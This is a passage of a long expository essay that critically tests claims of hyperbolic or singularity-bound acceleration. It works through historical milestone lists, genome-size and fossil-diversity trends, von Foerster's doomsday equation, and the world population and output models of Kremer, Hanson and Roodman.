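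The two constants are also less alike than they look, because they belong to equations with slightly different exponents, and the effect of that difference grows over billions of years. At 100,000 years before the end point, the equation for the canonical set gives a gap of about 50,000 years and the one for Panov's list gives about 59,000. At a billion years, they give about 520 million and 650 million. Panov's gaps are longer because he named fewer events. According to Korotayev, *C* is also closer to 1 than to 2 if one measures *x* from the middle of each gap instead of the start.

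Panov and Modis were bound to get similar singularity dates, because both wrote in the first years of this century and considered the middle and end of the previous one important. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, and the next comes in 1991 for Panov and 1995 for Modis. The fitted curves put each new milestone about half or three-fifths of the way from the previous one to the singularity. A gap of 41 or 45 years after 1950 therefore implies a singularity between about 2018 and 2039, and the earlier gaps determine the exact year.

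### When one variable contains the other

A regression usually tests whether two separately measured things are related, such as rainfall and harvests. In the milestone plots, however, the time to the next event is part of the time remaining before the end point. If a milestone is 568 years from the end point and the next one comes 314 years later, those 314 years are included in the 568, along with the 254 that follow. The time to the next event can't be longer than the time remaining, so the two must rise and fall together to some extent.

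Korotayev encountered this problem himself when he extended his analysis from the Earth to the early universe. He listed the phases that followed the Big Bang, from the first instant to the later generations of stars, and plotted their rate against the time since the Big Bang. The fit was even better than for the Earth, with an R² of 0.999996, which he concedes in the same paper "seems too good". Each phase tends to begin so long after the previous one that the gap between them is nearly equal to the age of the universe at that point. The rate, which is one divided by the gap, is then almost the same as one divided by the age, so the curve follows from the definition, whatever the data are. He concludes that the regression is not a good test for a singularity.

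As another test, he plotted the logarithm of each event's time against its place in the list, which gives a straight line for a perfect geometric series. His ten cosmic events scored 0.97, with each about 40 million times later than the one before. But this test is also biased towards the law, because any list in order of date must rise. Ten dates scattered at random on a logarithmic timeline would typically score about 0.93. The 26 canonical milestones that have a gap after them score 0.998, against about 0.97 for as many random dates, so they are again more regular than chance.

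Korotayev's objection applies somewhat less strongly to his earlier regressions. On Earth, each milestone is only two or three times closer to the end than the one before, so the gap between milestones can vary considerably as a share of the remaining time. But that share can't vary nearly as much as the remaining time itself, which is why even a random list scores 0.96.

Statisticians have known about such correlations since the 1890s. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, retell a story by the statistician Karl Pearson in which an imp shuffles the bones of many skeletons, so that each "skeleton" contains bones from several animals. A biologist then divides the lengths of each skeleton's thigh bone and shin bone by the length of its upper arm bone. The two ratios are closely correlated, which seems to confirm that the bones are grouped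 correctly. They are correlated despite the shuffling because both have the same arm bone length in the denominator.

Research on animal growth offers a closer parallel to the milestone line. If mammals' weaning weight is plotted against their adult weight on logarithmic axes, the slope is close to 1. The slope would still be 1 if weaning weight were a random fraction of adult weight, different for every species, and R² would also be high if the adults ranged from shrews to whales. In *Response to Comment on “The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories”*, Nee, Colegrave and colleagues (2006) therefore argued against some biologists' inference that such a fit proves the ratio is nearly constant across species and must reflect a deep constraint on evolution.

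Their critics Savage, White and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on "The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories"*, accused them of confusing two meanings of "invariant" and said that their random model did not match the observed data. A real ratio may vary much less than a random one, and the low variation then needs an explanation. The fractions in the milestone lists do vary much less, but one can only see this by looking at the fractions themselves, because R² is close to 1 in either case.

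### Rates that fall with the interval

Biologists have spent four decades on a puzzle much like the milestone line. In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed that rates of evolution depend on the time span over which they are measured. Changes in the size or shape of animals seem fast over a few generations and very slow over millions of years. On a log-log plot, the rates fall along a line with a slope of about −1. According to *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), this means that the changes are just as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. Dividing the same change by a thousand times as many years gives a rate a thousand times lower.

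Stephen Jay Gould, another palaeontologist, answered in 1984 that the smooth curve was an artefact, partly of mathematics and partly of psychology. A rate is a change divided by a time, so plotting it against that time produces a downward slope unless the change grows fast enough with time to cancel it. The psychological part comes from what people choose to measure. They don't record changes too small to notice, and animals that have changed beyond recognition are hard to compare, so the recorded changes tend to be of middling size over any interval.

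Geologists had found the same pattern in sediment. In 1981, Peter Sadler showed that sediment appears to build up more slowly the longer the period one averages over. A river may lay down several centimetres in one flood, but an average over a million years also includes long periods when nothing settled or when erosion removed earlier deposits. The slope reflects these real interruptions, so it isn't simply an artefact, but it doesn't show that rivers deposit sediment faster today than they used to.

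Evolution can also pause or reverse. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, lists reversals of direction among the proposed causes of the pattern, along with plotting a ratio against its denominator. If a species drifts at random, growing larger for a while and then smaller, its net change increases only with the square root of time. The measured rate then falls with a slope of −1/2, although the underlying process never slows down. *Three modes of evolution?* reports that the slope moves towards −1/2 over the longest intervals. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of Evolution on the Time Scale of the Evolutionary Process*, used the way rates scale with the interval to distinguish steady change in one direction from change with no overall direction.

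De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, worked out how much of the relationship between evolutionary rate and time is inevitable. On logarithmic axes, the slope of rate against time equals the slope of accumulated change against time minus 1. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the length of the interval, the slope for rate is exactly −1. It is positive only if change accelerates with time, which few models of evolution predict over long periods. They reanalysed six datasets, the largest with more than 5,000 records of vertebrate body size, and found that differences in time alone explained over 99 per cent of the relationship. They recommend plotting change, rather than rate, against time.

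O'Meara and Beaulieu trace the slope to errors of measurement. Suppose that someone compares two fossils and gets the difference in length wrong by a millimetre. Over a thousand years this adds a millimetre per thousand years to the rate, but over a million years it adds only a thousandth of that. In general,

measured rate = true rate + error / time

The second term is a hyperbola. To see how much it mattered, O'Meara and Beaulieu randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in five datasets, on subjects ranging from DNA to extinctions, and recalculated the rates. If the original pattern had contained much information about evolution, the shuffling should have destroyed that pattern. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9 per cent of the variation, while curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6 per cent on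 average.

The milestone plots also count every milestone as one event, so the amount of change is fixed in advance and only the time varies. If *d* is the gap between one milestone and the next, a log-log plot of the rate 1/*d* against *d* would have a slope of −1 and an R² of exactly 1, whatever the data. Korotayev plots the rate against the time remaining instead. But on both lists the gap is always between a third and four-fifths of the time remaining, so on a scale of billions of years the two plots are hard to tell apart.

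The milestone line holds up better in one respect. Shuffling the changes left the biologists' curves almost as they were, but shuffling the milestone gaps would ruin the fit, because the longest gaps would no longer all come first. The order of the gaps is therefore real information about the list. But biologists find falling rates in fossil series that ended millions of years ago, so their pattern can't come from a general speeding up towards the present. Regression on the finished dates can't show whether the milestone pattern does, because that depends on how people made the list.

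### How to test a power law

Scientists in many fields have found straight lines on log-log plots and claimed to have discovered a power law. In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, now the standard advice on checking such claims. They dealt with how often values of different sizes occur, as with the populations of cities, but most of their advice also applies to rates over time. They warned against relying on R², because data from quite different distributions can also produce a nearly straight line and a high R². They recommended simulating data from the fitted power law to see whether the real data deviate from it more than chance allows, and then comparing it with other curves, which may fit as well or better.

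O'Meara and Beaulieu compared a full model, which included a hyperbola, a constant rate and a steady trend, with simpler versions that left out one or more of these. They ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit but penalizes each extra parameter. They also tested the method on simulated family trees with a constant rate of branching, and it correctly produced a flat line. With very noisy data, it sometimes detected trends that did not exist, and they advise against drawing strong biological conclusions from weaker trends.

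Modis's original analysis of the milestones compared an exponential fit, which leads to a singularity, with a logistic one. The logistic fit was better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30, and it put the fastest growth at about 1990. Modis warned that these percentages left out some sources of error, and both curves were acceptable. The same dates that fit a hyperbola with an R² of 0.999 also fit a curve with no singularity, because the two curves differ only at the very end, where there are few points.

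A convincing test would start with a rule for what counts as a milestone, written before anyone looks at the dates. People who did not know what the list was for would then apply the rule, using the same standard for bacteria as for computers, and record what they left out.

The next step would be to test the hyperbola against an exponential, a logistic and a model based only on how compilers select events, using dates that were not part of the original fit. World histories written in other centuries could supply some of these dates. If the hyperbola predicted them better than the selection model did, Korotayev's interpretation would have much stronger support than an R² of 0.999 can give it. Until then, quantities that can be measured at every date, such as genome size or human population, offer a better chance of detecting a law, because their values do not depend on which events a historian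 selects.

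## Biological measures that need no list of events

In biology, such quantities include genome length, brain size relative to body size, and the number of kinds of marine animals. If life has sped up in the way the milestone line implies, at least some of these should have grown hyperbolically, but none clearly has. The functional part of the genome seems to have grown roughly exponentially, or faster for a time and then slower, and the hyperbolic growth in the fossil record depends heavily on how one corrects for missing fossils.

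### A clock made of genomes

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and its length is the number of base pairs, or letters, it contains. Total length is a poor guide to complexity, because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans. Much of that DNA consists of repeats with no known function. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, therefore tried to count only functional DNA that doesn't duplicate other DNA, using five groups of organisms.

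| Group | Years ago | Functional genome (base pairs) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | 3.5 billion | 500,000 | Smallest known genomes, from parasites |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2 billion | 2.9 million | Smallest known genome, from a parasite |
| Worms | 1 billion | 73 million | Three-quarters of a roundworm's genome |
| Fish | 500 million | 133 million | A third of a pufferfish's genome |
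| Mammals | 125 million | 480 million | 15 per cent of a typical mammal's genome |

On a lin-log plot, the five points lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.97:

log₁₀ *y* = 8.64 + 0.89*x*

Here *y* is the size of the functional genome and *x* is time in billions of years, with the present at zero and the past negative. On this line, genome size grows about 7.8-fold every billion years, doubling roughly every 340 million years. To find when the genome was one base pair long, Sharov set the logarithm to zero, which gives *x* = −8.64/0.89 = −9.7. This would put the origin of life almost ten billion years ago, more than five billion years before the Earth formed.

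Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, concluded that life must have reached Earth from elsewhere. They compared the line to Moore's law, by which computer complexity doubles every 18 months. They gave a doubling time for genomes of 376 million years, which does not quite match the 7.8-fold growth in the original regression.

On this evidence, the percentage growth rate of genomes has not increased. By contrast, the milestone line implies that the time it takes the rate of milestones to double shrinks from 1.75 billion years at Sharov's first point to about 60 million years at the last.

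### Extending the line before the Earth

Most of Sharov's ten billion years come before his oldest data point. His line doubles about 29 times between one base pair and the present, and nearly two-thirds of those doublings also come before that point. Sharov defended extending the line back by arguing that early life is unlikely to have evolved faster than later life, because its machinery for reading genes was so crude that most mutations would have been fatal. He added that if life began on Earth, its genome must have grown a hundred-thousandfold in a few hundred million years, and then only about a thousandfold in the next 3.5 billion.

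The journal printed the reports of Sharov's three reviewers with the paper, and none of them found the argument that life began before the Earth formed convincing. Eugene Koonin pointed out that all life was prokaryotic for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, a period for which the graph has one point. He knew of no evidence that the largest prokaryotic genomes had grown during that time or since. He thought complexity rose quickly at first, then stayed level until eukaryotes appeared, when it rose again. Sharov replied that slower growth in prokaryotes would make life even older, but this follows only if complexity did not rise quickly at the start.

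Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had adopted, called the paper an example of how not to analyse data. He compared its extrapolation to using the downward trend in his own finishing times from four marathons to predict when he would run faster than sound.

Uncertain dates are another problem, though a weaker objection than the assumption that the rate never changed. They make a fitted line flatter, so it reaches one base pair at an earlier date. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, assumed typical errors of 500 million years and made the slope 1.14 times steeper to compensate. This moved the origin of life to about 8.5 billion years ago, with a 95 per cent range that just includes the age of the Earth. The five points are therefore compatible with an origin on Earth. But for the line itself to reach one base pair 4.5 billion years ago, the slope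 would have to be made 2.7 times steeper, which by their formula means typical errors of about 1.8 billion years.

*Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (Juckett, 2026) still relies on that assumption, though it uses more data. It draws on 25,987 genomes and six other measures, including the volume of a cell and the energy needed to build one. Its estimated starting dates range from 7.2 to 10.5 billion years ago, with a mean of 8.6 billion. The sample is thousands of times larger than Sharov's, but it has only about twice as many dates because the genomes come from only a dozen groups of organisms, each plotted at one date. More than 21,000 of the genomes are bacterial.

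Juckett calls the analysis speculative and says that it assumes steady growth. As genomes get longer, the number of genes rises only a third as steeply in eukaryotes as in prokaryotes. Juckett restored the steeper trend by adding the logarithm of the number of cell types to the logarithm of the number of genes. Cell types may well belong in a measure of complexity, but if one chooses a measure because it keeps the line straight, the line is no longer evidence of steady growth.

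### Faster than exponential, then slower

Sharov considered only an exponential curve, but Markov, Anisimov and Korotayev compared several curves in *Relationship between Genome Size and Organismal Complexity* (2019, first published in Russian in 2010). They used nine nested groups, from all living things to primates. For each group, they took the smallest genome of any living species as an estimate of the least DNA such an organism needs. They left out parasites and symbionts that live inside other cells, because these can lose genes that free-living organisms need.

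Among curves with two adjustable parameters, including the hyperbola, the exponential fitted best, with an R² of 0.914. A double-exponential curve, which has a third parameter, reached 0.979. On that curve, the doubling time falls from about 2.5 billion years at the origin of life to about 100 million years today.

The data themselves are less smooth. The doubling times below are calculated from the sizes and dates in the study.

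| Interval | Millions of years ago | Smallest genome (millions of base pairs) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life to eukaryotes | 4,000–2,000 | 1.3 to 9.2 | 710 million years |
| Eukaryotes to animals | 2,000–1,250 | 9.2 to 19.6 | 690 million years |
| Animals to chordates | 1,250–575 | 19.6 to 68.6 | 370 million years |
| Chordates to vertebrates | 575–540 | 68.6 to 342 | 15 million years |
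| Vertebrates to four-limbed animals | 540–375 | 342 to 931 | 110 million years |
| Four-limbed animals to mammals | 375–220 | 931 to 1,695 | 180 million years |
| Mammals to primates | 220–65 | 1,695 to 2,215 | 400 million years |

Growth sped up until the Cambrian explosion, when early vertebrates duplicated their whole genome twice, and then slowed. In the last interval, growth was no faster than before the Cambrian, although the double-exponential curve is steepest there. Markov and colleagues accept that the explosive phase had essentially ended by the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago.

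*Complication of Animal Genomes in the Course of the Evolution Slowed Down* (Skladnev, Klykov and Kurakov, 2013) fits an S-shaped curve to the same nine points, with an R² of 0.994 on a logarithmic scale. The model divides history into four phases with different growth constants, so nine points are too few to test it. But the slowdown is visible in the table without any model.

Markov and colleagues also suggest why genomes might grow faster than exponentially. If every stretch of DNA has the same chance of being copied by accident, a genome grows at a rate proportional to its length, which gives exponential growth. New genes also form when pieces of two old genes join. The number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of genes, and growth at a rate proportional to that square is hyperbolic. A mixture of the two processes would produce growth between exponential and hyperbolic.

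The number of genes has not grown like this, though. Humans have about 20,000, roughly as many as the roundworm *C. elegans*. Markov and colleagues explain humans' greater complexity by the way cells edit the copies of a gene to make several proteins from it, which happens with about 94 per cent of human genes but only 15 per cent of the worm's. If they are right, there is little left for the hyperbolic mechanism to explain.

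### Following the lineage that leads to us

Sharov and Markov's group both follow the line of descent that leads to mammals. Sharov left out plants partly because he wanted the "best performing" groups. Thale cress, a small flowering plant, has a functional genome about a third the size of a mammal's, although by his dates flowering plants and mammals appeared at about the same time. He also estimated that genomes grew only 2.5-fold per billion years in bacteria and 1.9-fold in archaea, the other main group of prokaryotes, even when he used the largest known genome in each group.

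Using nested groups also introduces a bias. A group cannot contain a genome smaller than the smallest one in the larger group around it, so the series of minimum sizes cannot fall, regardless of what happened in evolution. Markov and colleagues regard the rise at every step as evidence that genome size and complexity go together. At several steps, however, the next group has only a small share of the larger group's species, as primates do among mammals, so the species with the smallest genome would probably have been outside it anyway.

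Their table would give a very different history for another lineage. Among reptiles, birds and mammals, the smallest genome they found is the common pheasant's, at 951 million base pairs. Tracing nested groups towards the pheasant would give that same minimum for the whole group, for birds and for pheasants, with no growth in 315 million years. The smallest genome in the table belongs to *Pelagibacter*, a marine bacterium, and the minimum for groups leading to it would stay at 1.3 million base pairs for four billion years.

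People can reasonably trace their own origins, but the history of one successful lineage can't show that evolution in general moves toward species able to study their past. Any such species will find that its ancestors became more capable of this study, even if that hardly ever happened in other lineages.

### Brains and the rising maximum

The same problem affects brain size, which seems a more natural link between biology and technology. Large animals tend to have large brains, so biologists compare a brain with the size expected for the animal's body. In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison defined the encephalization quotient, with both weights in grams, as

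brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

An average mammal has an encephalization quotient of about 1 and a human about 7. In the early 1980s, the Canadian palaeontologist Dale Russell argued that the highest level of brain development among animals had risen exponentially over hundreds of millions of years, and considered what this might mean for intelligent life on other planets.

The maximum can rise even if most lineages do not. If the chart shows the highest value reached so far, it can't fall, even when later values are lower. Even the highest value among living animals can grow exponentially by chance. Suppose that the number of lineages doubles every 100 million years, and that in the same time the relative brain size of each lineage drifts up or down at random, typically by a factor of two. The average on a logarithmic scale stays the same, but the maximum doubles about every 85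 million years because more lineages mean more chances of an extreme value.

In general, if the number of lineages grows at a rate *r*, and the logarithm of brain size gains a variance of σ² per unit of time, the logarithm of the maximum eventually rises at a speed of

σ√(2*r*)

This is constant, so the maximum follows a straight line on a lin-log plot even though no lineage tends to evolve a larger brain. If the number of lineages stopped increasing, the maximum would rise more and more slowly. Exponential growth in a maximum is therefore weak evidence of a drive towards larger brains. The same applies to genomes if one picks the most successful group at each date.

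A better test is to count the lineages in which a measure rises and those in which it falls. Genome size does not favour a general upward trend. Markov and colleagues report that reduction is more common than growth in the evolution of prokaryotes, and that birds and bats lost DNA as they adapted to flight. The case for a trend is stronger for brains. Encephalization and the ability to learn increased in mammals during the last 66 million years, and dolphins evolved very large brains independently of our ancestors.

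The maximum may be all that matters for explaining technology, since one species was enough to build computers, but its past rise doesn't establish a law that one can extend. Brains in our lineage roughly tripled in size in about three million years and then stopped growing before anyone invented farming, so everything from farming to the Internet came from brains of about the same size.

### Counting kinds of animals

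A count of all kinds of animals avoids both problems, because it includes every lineage and the total can fall, as it does in mass extinctions. It is also the best biological evidence for hyperbolic growth. *The dynamics of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity* (Markov and Korotayev, 2007) found that a hyperbola described the number of marine genera (groups of closely related species) over the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years, far better than an exponential or logistic curve.

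The idea came partly from a 2005 conference near Moscow, where one chart showed the population of China over about 2,500 years and another showed the number of marine genera over 542 million years. In *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, Korotayev, Markov and Grinin recall that the similarity between the charts struck them and made them look for a common cause. The article gives these results for fossil diversity.

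| What is counted | R², exponential | R², hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Marine genera | 0.463 | 0.854 |
| Marine species | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Continental genera | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Marine and continental genera together | 0.67 | 0.95 |

They propose that a feedback between diversity and community structure produces the hyperbola. More genera make communities more complex and stable, so genera survive longer and their number grows faster. New species may also create opportunities for others. If the number of genera grows at a rate proportional to its square, the result is a hyperbola. But they report that growth sped up in the age of dinosaurs mainly because fewer genera died out, and again in the last 66 million years mainly because more new ones appeared. They infer that different feedbacks probably operated in the two eras, which makes a single smooth law less likely.

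A larger difficulty is that palaeontologists find only some of the genera that lived, and younger rocks generally yield more and better-preserved fossils. The way researchers count can add to this bias. *Phanerozoic parasitism and marine metazoan diversity* explains that the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski based his influential estimates on the first and last recorded occurrence of each genus and assumed that it existed throughout the time between. A living clam genus with one fossil from 80 million years ago therefore counts for all 80 million years, while an extinct genus that lasted just as long counts in full only if someone has found fossils from both ends of its existence. *Variations in climate habitability parameters and their effect on Earth's biosphere* also warns that counting methods can favour living groups, whose record is much more plentiful.

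One remedy is to draw comparable samples from every period and count the genera in each, so that a period does not look richer just because collectors found more fossils from it. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, applied this to records of 3.5 million specimens. They could reproduce the steep rise towards the present with older methods, but with standardized sampling they found only a modest rise and no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. Diversity in the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago, was less than twice that of the middle Palaeozoic.

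Such a small increase is hard to reconcile with a hyperbola that reaches its singularity soon. A hyperbola doubles each time the time left before its singularity halves, so less than a doubling between 400 million and 10 million years ago would put the singularity more than 380 million years in the future. Over the period covered by fossils, such a curve would look much like an exponential.

Korotayev and colleagues answer part of this objection by citing work from 2004 suggesting that the biases in counts of genera within single communities largely cancel out, so that the real increase was probably larger than it appears. But Alroy and colleagues found less than a doubling both locally and globally. The hyperbola for continental life faces a similar challenge, at least for vertebrates. *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact* (Close, Benson and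 colleagues, 2020) traces the apparent growth to differences in where fossils had been found.

Sampling bias in the sea also depends on location, so comparing equal numbers of fossils is not necessarily fair, as *Global Phanerozoic biodiversity* points out. Coral reefs hold about a third of today's marine species on 0.1 per cent of the Earth's surface, according to the 2025 study *Reefal regions were biodiversity hotspots throughout the Phanerozoic*. A period whose surviving rocks include many reefs could therefore look unusually diverse. *Staking out the frontiers*, from 2026, lists body size, the minerals in skeletons and researchers' interests as further sources of bias. The corrected curves are not final either, but they remove the steep recent rise that made the hyperbola fit so much better than the exponential.

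### Can one law cover genes and machines?

If a single law had governed all three quantities, we would expect them to speed up together. Markov and colleagues place the explosive growth of genomes in the Palaeozoic and the explosive growth of biodiversity in the last 100 to 150 million years, when the groups that diversified were mainly molluscs and insects. Our ancestors' brains grew fastest only in the last few million years.

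They still see these as stages of one accelerating process, in which life extracts information from its surroundings and stores it. DNA was the first store, followed by nervous systems, speech and writing. Once better stores existed, the genome was under less pressure to grow. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of paradigm shifts, and it is plausible as an outline of history.

But some of the acceleration comes from changing what one measures. Functional genomes double about every 340 million years, while Sharov and Gordon give about 20 years for what they call human functional complexity and 18 months for computers. Always switching to the fastest-growing quantity produces shorter and shorter doubling times, even if each quantity grows at a constant percentage rate or has already levelled off.

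A fair test would measure genomes, brains and libraries in the same unit and add them up. The total might well accelerate, because the fastest-growing part would eventually make up nearly all of it. But the growth rate of genomes does not determine when brains or books appear. Unless some further law fixed those dates, the total would be a succession of separate growth curves, and one could not calculate a singularity date from the earlier ones.

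## World population and economic output

World population grew faster than exponentially for a very long time. Its annual growth rate rose from a few hundredths of a per cent in antiquity to about 2 per cent in the 1960s, and a hyperbola fitted its size well. Growth then slowed as people had fewer children. World output followed a similar path. It is much harder to say whether the earlier acceleration was smooth or came in a few jumps, because most figures for years before 1500 rest on very little evidence.

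### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the simplest hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

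The decimal date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, so the article gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day population would become infinite. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020), which calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The article also contains a joke that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

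In most models of animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues justified the curve by arguing that people can communicate, and so can work together against nature. A larger population might then cope better with its environment and grow faster.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula is less accurate for the distant past. It gives a population of 16 million in 10,000 BC, about four times the usual estimate, and puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

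The table compares the curve with population estimates in billions. The growth rates are yearly averages for the decade that starts in each row.

| Year | Curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |

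The growth rate stopped following the curve in the 1970s, when it began to fall instead of rising. The population took longer to drop below the curve because it had been above it. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the curve in 1994. By 2000 it was about 800 million below. When the date arrived in November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by a little over 0.8 per cent a year, less than half the rate of the 1960s.

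### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the hyperbola from two assumptions. The economist Michael Kremer began with a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *AP*^α

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *P* is population. The exponent α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

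The first assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until output per person, *AP*^(α−1), falls to a fixed subsistence level. Better technology therefore increases the population but not long-run output per person, and the growth rate of population is 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology.

The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, so a larger population improves technology faster for everyone:

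(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *gP*

where *g* is the research productivity of one person. Combining the two gives

(d*P*/d*t*)/*P* = *cP*, with *c* = *g*/(1 − α)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth.

The model assumes that each idea improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each idea added only a fixed amount, the growth rate would be proportional to *P*^α, where α is about two-thirds. Population would still grow faster than exponentially and become infinite at a finite date.

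Kremer tested the equation on 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, with an R² of 0.92. That slope corresponds to a hyperbola with 191 billion in the numerator, close to von Foerster's 179 billion. But fast growth in the twentieth century dominates the regression. When Kremer gave longer intervals more weight, R² fell to 0.62.

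One can also calculate *c* separately for each period from Kremer's population figures. If population followed a single hyperbola, the last column below would have the same value in every row. The final row uses a population of 8.3 billion for 2026.

| Period | Population at start and end | Average growth a year | *c* (percentage points per billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 125,000 to 4 million | 0.00035% | 0.8 |
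| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 0.037% | 2.4 |
| 1–1600 | 170 million to 545 million | 0.073% | 0.25 |
| 1600–1960 | 545 million to 3.0 billion | 0.48% | 0.42 |
| 1960–1990 | 3.0 billion to 5.3 billion | 1.9% | 0.48 |
| 1990–2026 | 5.3 billion to 8.3 billion | 1.2% | 0.19 |

Average growth rose in every period until 1990, as Kremer argued. However, *c* was about ten times higher before AD 1 than in the following 1,600 years. The same mechanism may have operated throughout, but no single hyperbola describes the whole period.

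### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test compares separated regions, so it does not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and separated several populations that had started with similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
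|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer ranks the four regions' technology in the same order as their size. The Americas had cities and farming, while most Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island.

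This is better evidence for the mechanism than the regression is, because a general acceleration of history for some other reason would not favour large regions. But there are only five cases, and larger landmasses have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer chose *c* to match the density of the Old World, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. Matching the Old World's density also required a *c* more than six times as high as in the regression.

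### One curve or several

Economic output should show the feedback more directly than population, because it also includes rising incomes. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to one million BC. *Hyperbolic growth* uses a later version of these estimates to list the doubling times since the year 0. Up to 1975, they were 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

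Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) argues from such figures that an economist in ancient Egypt could have predicted a singularity in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. Von Foerster calculated a larger margin of error, up to 300 years, for a prediction by Charlemagne, who lived more than two thousand years after the Egyptian economist. The economist would also have needed estimates of world output, which nobody had.

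The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a few periods of steady growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted two models to 54 estimates of output, mostly DeLong's. One adds four exponential curves, and the other blends three and lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three blended curves |
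|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson's two models each had an average error of less than 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But each of his models has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three, so his models were bound to fit the data more closely.

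Hanson preferred the blended model, in which industry overtakes farming in 2020. Growth should then be the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 per cent a year. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7 per cent a year. The model had fitted the past very well but overestimated growth over the next two decades.

Hanson's reading allows for another acceleration. He calculated that if the next transition resembles earlier ones, the economy could start doubling about every two weeks. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects a growth mode that doubles output every month or faster to begin within about a century, though he concedes that the data on early periods are poor.

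### Roodman's random shocks

A smooth hyperbola leaves no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built them into the growth process. The model in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is roughly

growth rate = *sY*^*B* + δ + random shock

where *Y* is output, *s* is the share reinvested and δ is usually a small loss from decay. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If *B* is positive, growth speeds up as output rises. A shock also has lasting effects, because a plague that reduces output today reduces growth tomorrow.

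For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* was 0.55, so doubling output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from the previous observation. In projections from 2019, an eventual explosion was almost certain, with an even chance that it would come by 2047. Versions that included estimates back to one million BC gave median dates of 2041 and 2060, depending on whether they used annual or ten-yearly figures after 1950.

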